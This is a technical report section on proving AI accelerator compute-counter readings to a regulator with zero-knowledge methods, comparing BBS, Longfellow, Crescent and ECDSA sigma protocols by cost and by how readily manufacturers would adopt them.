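None of these documents mentions compute counters. Two companies could follow all of them and still produce readings that a regulator can't add together, for example because one counts in units of 10^12 operations and the other in units of 10^9. A document called a counter profile would settle such choices.

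In this checklist, "specified" means a current draft gives enough detail for developers to write compatible software. "Drafted" means a draft covers the item but leaves a significant gap.

| Item | Status | What exists | What the profile must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer encoding | Drafted | Bormann's flag for signing a number directly | A security analysis, and a rule for unused counters |
| Units | Absent | A credential type that could fix the unit | The unit, the rounding rule and which operations count |
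| Reporting period | Absent | Integer timestamps for issue and expiry | Start and end times, and a trusted source for the date |
| Freshness of the proof | Specified | A nonce and the verifier's name in every presentation | Nothing |
| Freshness of the reading | Absent | Nothing | The regulator's unpredictable number for each period |
| Range bounds | Drafted | A lower and an upper bound, up to 2^64 apart | The legal limit and a byte format |
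| Summation | Absent | Commitments that the verifier can add | Which readings to add, and a proof about their total |
| Chip keys | Absent | BBS key generation and public-key formats | Certificates, a registry and revocation |

Some of the gaps are easy to fill. Bormann's format requires every credential to name its type in the signed header, so the profile could define a type for compute readings that specifies the unit.

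The profile should require a zero for any unused counter, instead of the dummy value that Bormann uses for empty fields. In Bormann, an issuer puts a fixed dummy value in every field it doesn't use, so that all credentials of one type have the same length. For a number field, the dummy value is a hash, which is almost certainly an enormous number. Suppose the profile has separate counters for 8-bit and 16-bit operations, and an older chip has no 8-bit counter. If the chip followed the general rule, the dummy value would go into the fleet's total, and an honest operator would almost certainly be unable to prove that the total was below the limit.

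The design described earlier put the regulator's number for each period in the signed header. Bormann recommends an identical header for all credentials of one type and puts details such as issue times in the signed fields. The number would therefore fit his format better as a sixth signed field that the operator always reveals.

Proving sums would take more work. Bormann proposes a public registry where anyone can add a new kind of sub-proof if a specification exists and an expert has checked it. A proof about the sum of two counters in one reading would fit this system. But a fleet's total spans 10,000 credentials, so the profile would need a separate report format that lists the readings and attaches one range proof to their sum.

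It is also unclear who would write the profile. The CFRG deals with algorithms, while most of the missing rules concern law, hardware and inspection. The IETF could define the file formats, but a regulator or treaty body would have to decide which operations count, how long a period lasts and which chips must report.

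## Cost compared with general-purpose proofs over ordinary signatures

In 2002, proving possession of an ordinary signature meant running the whole signature check as a circuit, gate by gate. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed their own signature scheme to avoid this. Today a phone can make such a proof in about a second, so an operator could leave the chip's ECDSA signature unchanged and generate the proof on its own servers.

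The circuit hashes the secret record, checks its signature and outputs a commitment to the counter. For a single chip, the circuit could also compare the counter with a limit directly. The hash and the signature check account for nearly all the computation.

### Why hashes and ECDSA are expensive in a circuit

These circuits can only add and multiply modulo a fixed prime, but SHA-256 works on bits. One of its basic operations is exclusive or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits a and b is 1. A circuit computes this as a + b − 2ab, which takes one multiplication. A processor can compute the exclusive or of two 32-bit words in a single instruction, while the circuit needs 32 multiplications.

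SHA-256 performs several operations of this kind in each of its 64 rounds, so one 64-byte block takes roughly 25,000 multiplications. An 80-byte reading needs two blocks, or about 50,000 multiplications, while comparing the counter with a limit takes about 64. With SHA-384, which Nvidia's hardware uses, a block takes about 2.5 times as many multiplications, but the reading fits into one block, so the total is similar.

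ECDSA causes a different problem because its curve usually uses a different prime from the circuit's. Suppose a circuit works modulo 101 and must check that 8·9 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The prover supplies the quotient, 3, and the circuit checks that 72 = 3·23 + 3. The circuit must also check that the quotient and the remainder are small enough. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could claim a remainder of 4 with the quotient 82, because 82·23 + 4 = 1890, which equals 72 modulo 101.

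The circuit also has to split each 256-bit number into pieces and check the size of every piece, so that no product wraps around. Checking one ECDSA signature involves multiplying two elliptic-curve points by 256-bit numbers, which takes thousands of multiplications done this way.

### How Longfellow works

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat built Longfellow at Google to prove statements about existing mobile driving licences. Its main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. Longfellow uses it to turn a claim about the circuit's output into claims about earlier and earlier steps, until only a claim about the inputs is left.

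For example, working modulo 101, let g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 5. The prover claims that the four values of g where x and y are each 0 or 1 sum to 27.

1. The prover adds up g over y only and sends the result, 7x + 10. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 10 and 17, add up to 27.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 4. The formula gives 38, so the prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 38.
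3. The prover sends g(4, y) = 12y + 13. The verifier checks that 13 + 25 = 38.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 6. The formula gives 85, and the verifier computes g(4, 6) himself and also gets 85.

A cheat who claimed a sum of 28 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula and the true one would almost always differ at a random x, and the cheat would have to keep lying until the last step. The method saves no work with two variables, but each extra variable doubles the length of the sum and adds only one round.

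The formulas would reveal something about the record, so Longfellow's prover sends only a commitment to them. It then uses another proof system, Ligero, to show that a verifier who saw the committed formulas would have accepted them. The formulas are much shorter than the original computation, so this proof takes less work than using Ligero on the whole computation. According to the Longfellow paper, the combination proves a SHA-256 hash about 20 times as fast as Ligero alone.

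In *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*, Frigo and shelat (2025) aimed for 1 megabyte of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory on the phone. They rejected any setup that needs secret parameters because they expected that getting everyone to agree on one would be difficult or impossible. They also gave up very short proofs to reduce computation on the phone.

### How Crescent works

Crescent, by Christian Paquin, Guru-Vamsi Policharla and Greg Zaverucha, makes nearly the opposite tradeoffs. It uses Groth16, a proof system with very short proofs that needs separate parameters for each circuit. Anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate those parameters could forge proofs, so users have to trust whoever generated them or generate them jointly. In the sample application described in Microsoft's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems*, a service generates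 the parameters in advance.

The work has two parts:

1. Prepare: the holder makes a Groth16 proof that the credential has a valid signature and that its fields have certain values. This takes a long time, but she does it only once per credential.
2. Show: she randomizes that proof so that verifiers can't match two presentations. For each field, she either reveals it, hides it or puts it into a Pedersen commitment. A sigma protocol ties the fields to the Groth16 proof.

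If the verifier also wants evidence that the credential is on the right phone, the holder adds a proof about a fresh ECDSA signature from the phone. That proof uses a third proof system, Spartan, on a curve chosen to suit ECDSA.

The Pedersen commitments are convenient for compute counters because the regulator could add them up. Longfellow has no ready-made way to do this, and new circuits are hard to write with its published tools.

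Separating the slow preparation from the showing is much less useful for a chip's readings than for a person's driving licence. A person may prepare a licence once and show it hundreds of times. A chip signs a new reading every month, and the operator might show each reading only once, so the operator would have to repeat the preparation every month for every chip.

### Measured times

The figures below are for identity documents, except those from *SpexPay*, whose proof covers two BBS+ credentials and shows that they name the same device. "Token" means a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data on the web.

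| System and hardware | Time to make | Time to check | Proof size | Setup parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow, licence, Pixel 6 Pro phone | 1.17 s | 0.68 s | about 300 kilobytes | none |
| Crescent, token, Xeon W-2133 workstation | 20 to 26 s once, then up to 1 s | under 1 s | 1 to 15 kilobytes | 593 megabytes |
| Crescent, licence, Xeon W-2133 workstation | 140 s once, then up to 1 s | under 1 s | 1 to 15 kilobytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
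| *SpexPay*, BBS+ | 0.046 s | 0.085 s | 857 bytes | none |

Longfellow seems to have become faster since its 2024 paper. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) lists its time on a phone as 500 milliseconds, with the same proof size.

They also describe a prototype from the company Ubique that allows a more direct comparison, since it contains both kinds of proof. Presenting a BBS credential together with a proof about an ECDSA signature from the phone takes 700 milliseconds and about 200 kilobytes. BBS accounts for only a few milliseconds and a negligible part of the size.

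BBS is sometimes slower than that. In *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes*, Lagos (2026) tested several privacy-preserving schemes on a desktop computer, a phone, a smartwatch and a cheap single-board computer. The times often differed by a factor of ten, depending on the hardware, the scheme and the programming language. The smartwatch took about 1.5 seconds to present a credential with the fastest unlinkable BBS variant.

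Flamini and colleagues also timed open-source Rust implementations of BBS and BBS+, and compared these schemes with salted hashes, Merkle trees, and the Camenisch–Lysyanskaya and Pointcheval–Sanders signatures. Their paper came out in May 2024, before Longfellow and Crescent, so it can't settle the comparison with circuits.

Measured times for BBS with a range proof are harder to find. Lehmann and Zacharakis provide a rough guide because they also use Bulletproofs, for a circuit with about 760 multiplications. On a laptop, that proof took 344 milliseconds to make and 54 milliseconds to check. A 64-bit range proof needs less than a tenth as many multiplications, so it should take well under 100 milliseconds to make. The fleet needs only one range proof, for its total.

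### How well the tests fit a compute counter

The Longfellow figure of 1.17 seconds covers two ECDSA signatures, a revocation check and an age check, whereas a chip's reading has only one signature. Handling the licence format takes the largest share of the computation in Longfellow, as parsing the credential does in Crescent. An 80-byte chip reading with every field in a fixed place would be much easier to process.

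However, both systems handle P-256, whereas Nvidia's chips probably sign with P-384, whose numbers are 50% longer. Crescent's result for the mobile licence is probably a better guide than its result for the token, because mobile licences use ECDSA, while many tokens use RSA signatures, which take less computation to check in a circuit.

The times were also measured on different hardware, Crescent's on a workstation and Longfellow's on a phone, so Longfellow's advantage is larger than the table shows. The operator would use servers, which should be faster than either.

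### Ten thousand readings

The table below estimates the work a single machine would need to do for the example fleet's monthly report if each reading took as long as one presentation in these tests. Only the BBS and Crescent rows include a way to add up hidden counters, and no row includes the range proof on the total.

| Method | Time to make | Time to check | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS, at *SpexPay*'s speed | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 4.16 megabytes |
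| Longfellow, on a phone | 3.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 3 gigabytes |
| Crescent, token | 56 hours or more | under 2.8 hours | 10 to 150 megabytes |
| Crescent, licence | 16 days or more | under 2.8 hours | 10 to 150 megabytes |

At five milliseconds each, the fleet's BBS proofs would take less than a minute in total. Even Lagos's smartwatch could generate them in about four hours.

All of these methods take little computing time by the standards of a company with 10,000 accelerators. The slowest method in the table needs about 390 hours on one workstation to cover a reporting period in which the accelerators run for a total of 6.72 million hours. A hundred workstations could prepare the proofs in about four hours. The relative difference in computing time between BBS and circuits is large, but the operator would hardly notice it in a monthly report.

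If proofs were due every hour, one computer running BBS at *SpexPay*'s speed could still keep up, but Longfellow would need four phones, and Crescent would need almost 400 workstations at the speed it achieved with the licence.

### One small proof for the whole fleet

With BBS, the data grows in proportion to the number of chips. A general-purpose proof can avoid this by covering all 10,000 readings at once. A Groth16 proof, for example, consists of three points, however large the circuit is.

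A single circuit could check every signature and add up the counters, but Groth16's parameters grow with the size of the circuit. If one reading needed 593 megabytes of parameters, as Crescent's token does, 10,000 readings would need almost 6 terabytes.

A recursive proof avoids the giant circuit. The operator makes a separate proof for each reading, then merges the proofs in pairs until one remains, which takes 9,999 merges in 14 rounds. Each merge produces a new proof that the two old ones are valid and that the operator added their hidden counters correctly. If each merge took 20 seconds, the same as proving a reading, the total work would double to about 111 hours, though many machines could share it. The final proof could also include the comparison with the limit, so the regulator would receive a single short file and check it in less than a second.

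Probably no one would need this for 10,000 chips, because the BBS report is about the size of a digital photo and the regulator has a month to check it. For a million chips, the report would be 416 megabytes. At *SpexPay*'s speed, one computer would take about 24 hours to check it, but several computers could divide the work.

A short proof would be more useful if thousands of people wanted to check the report, or if the number of chips were secret. With separate proofs, the regulator can count the readings. A recursive proof could hide that number, but its circuit would then also have to check the readings against an inventory so that the operator couldn't leave chips out.

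### Passing a BBS commitment to a circuit

An operator can combine the two approaches by using BBS for the signature and a circuit only for a complicated condition. Lehmann and Zacharakis build on this idea, using a committed disclosure as the input to the second proof.

Suppose a rule limited the total for the busiest 5,000 chips, to stop companies from concentrating their computing power in one large cluster. The operator would have to sort 10,000 hidden counters, which no simple set of linear equations can express. In a circuit, the operator could supply the sorted list and prove that no counter is larger than the one before it. With 30-bit counters, this takes about 300,000 multiplications, plus around 20,000 to show that the sorted list contains the same numbers as the commitments.

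If the circuit also had to check ordinary signatures, the hashes alone would take another 500 million multiplications. Bulletproofs can use the same curve and prime as BBS, so the hybrid also avoids the problem of two different primes.

### Proving an ordinary signature without a circuit

The reverse combination keeps the ordinary signature and replaces the circuit with a sigma protocol made for ECDSA. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) published a protocol that checks an ECDSA signature under a public key hidden in a commitment, so the verifier doesn't learn whose key it is. *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*, a July 2026 internet draft by Celi, Levin and colleagues, specifies a protocol of this kind for P-256.

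Lehmann and Zacharakis tested three ways to prove such a signature, each starting from a commitment on the BBS curve. They used a laptop with an Intel i5-1345U processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Method | Time to make | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with Plonk, on the BBS curve | 2,675 ms | 4.5 ms | 3.2 kilobytes |
| Circuit with Bulletproofs, on a curve that suits P-256 | 344 ms | 54 ms | 1.47 kilobytes |
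| Sigma protocol, no circuit | 356 ms | 680 ms | 172 kilobytes |

The Plonk version works modulo the BBS prime, so it has to emulate P-256's arithmetic. This is probably the main reason its proofs take so much longer to make, although the proof systems also differ. The Plonk times cover only the circuit, but Lehmann and Zacharakis expect the remaining steps to have little effect.

The two circuits use a trick to save work. The expensive step is to show that a hidden point Z is K·z, where K is a public point and z is secret. A circuit for this would have to go through z bit by bit and allow for both values of every bit. Instead, the prover commits to another point, R = K·r, with a random r. It receives a 128-bit challenge c and reveals s = c·z + r. The circuit then only has to check that

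K·s = Z·c + R

Both multipliers are now public, so the circuit needs no alternatives, and c is only half as long as z.

These protocols all assume that the message is public and the key is hidden. With a chip's reading, the counter is normally hidden and the regulator may know the key, which greatly affects the cost.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and r comes from a random point R. If h is the hash of the record, G the curve's fixed point and Q the chip's public key, the signature is valid when

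R·s = G·h + Q·r

The operator could show R and use a simple sigma protocol to prove that it knows s and h, since the equation is linear in both. But anyone can find numbers that satisfy the equation. A cheat picks random scalars a and b, sets R = G·a + Q·b, gets r from R, and takes s = r/b and h = a·r/b. The cheat has no record with the hash h, so this isn't a forgery in practice. To rule out this cheat, the operator must also prove that h is the hash of a record that contains the counter, which requires a circuit.

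The hash takes about 50,000 multiplications, compared with 760 in the Bulletproofs circuit for the signature. At the same speed per multiplication, a proof for one reading would take more than 20 seconds, so proofs for the fleet would again take over two days on one laptop.

A dedicated protocol works much better if the chip signs a commitment to its counter instead of the plain count. The regulator can then see the whole signed message and compute its hash. The protocol would hide which chip signed, which signed commitments alone do not do. Faz-Hernández and colleagues combine their protocol with a proof that the hidden key is on a list.

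In the Bulletproofs version, the proofs for 10,000 readings would take about 57 minutes to make and nine minutes to check, and would total 14.7 megabytes. In the version without a circuit, they would take about as long to make but two hours to check, and would total 1.72 gigabytes. Both versions would also need the list proofs. Because both reveal part of each signature, two regulators who received the same reading could match their copies. As with all issuer hiding, anyone who stole one key could sign for the whole fleet.

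### What decides the choice

All of these methods are computationally feasible for a fleet of 10,000 chips with a monthly limit on their total compute. The choice between them depends more on what the manufacturer is willing to change.

Paquin (2024) argues that BBS requires too many changes. Even after the IETF work is finished, companies would have to build the new algorithm into many products, just when they are preparing for post-quantum cryptography. Paquin co-authored Crescent, so he has a reason to favour existing signatures, but his argument seems even stronger for accelerators than for identity cards, because the chip itself would have to make the BBS signature.

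Lehmann and Zacharakis, who work on BBS credentials, argue the opposite. They note that efforts to standardize circuit-based proof systems have gone on for over eight years without agreement, that developers must redesign and recertify a large circuit for each new feature, and that small errors in circuits have repeatedly caused serious vulnerabilities. However, Trail of Bits, an outside firm, reviewed Longfellow's code in 2025, and the developers corrected the high-severity problems.

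Both arguments leave out the signed commitment, which is also an option for compute counters. The manufacturer already has to change something to get the count signed, and if it also adds the commitment, the operator needs neither BBS nor a circuit for the fleet's total. A general-purpose proof over an ordinary signature makes most sense if the manufacturer will add only the count to an existing signed report and the operator won't show its counters to a reissuing service.

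A general-purpose proof may also become more attractive when chips switch to ML-DSA. Longfellow's proof system relies on hash functions, so quantum computers aren't known to break it, as they would Crescent's. Someone would have to write a circuit for ML-DSA and replace the Pedersen commitments, which would be a lot of work, but BBS can't protect against quantum forgery at all.
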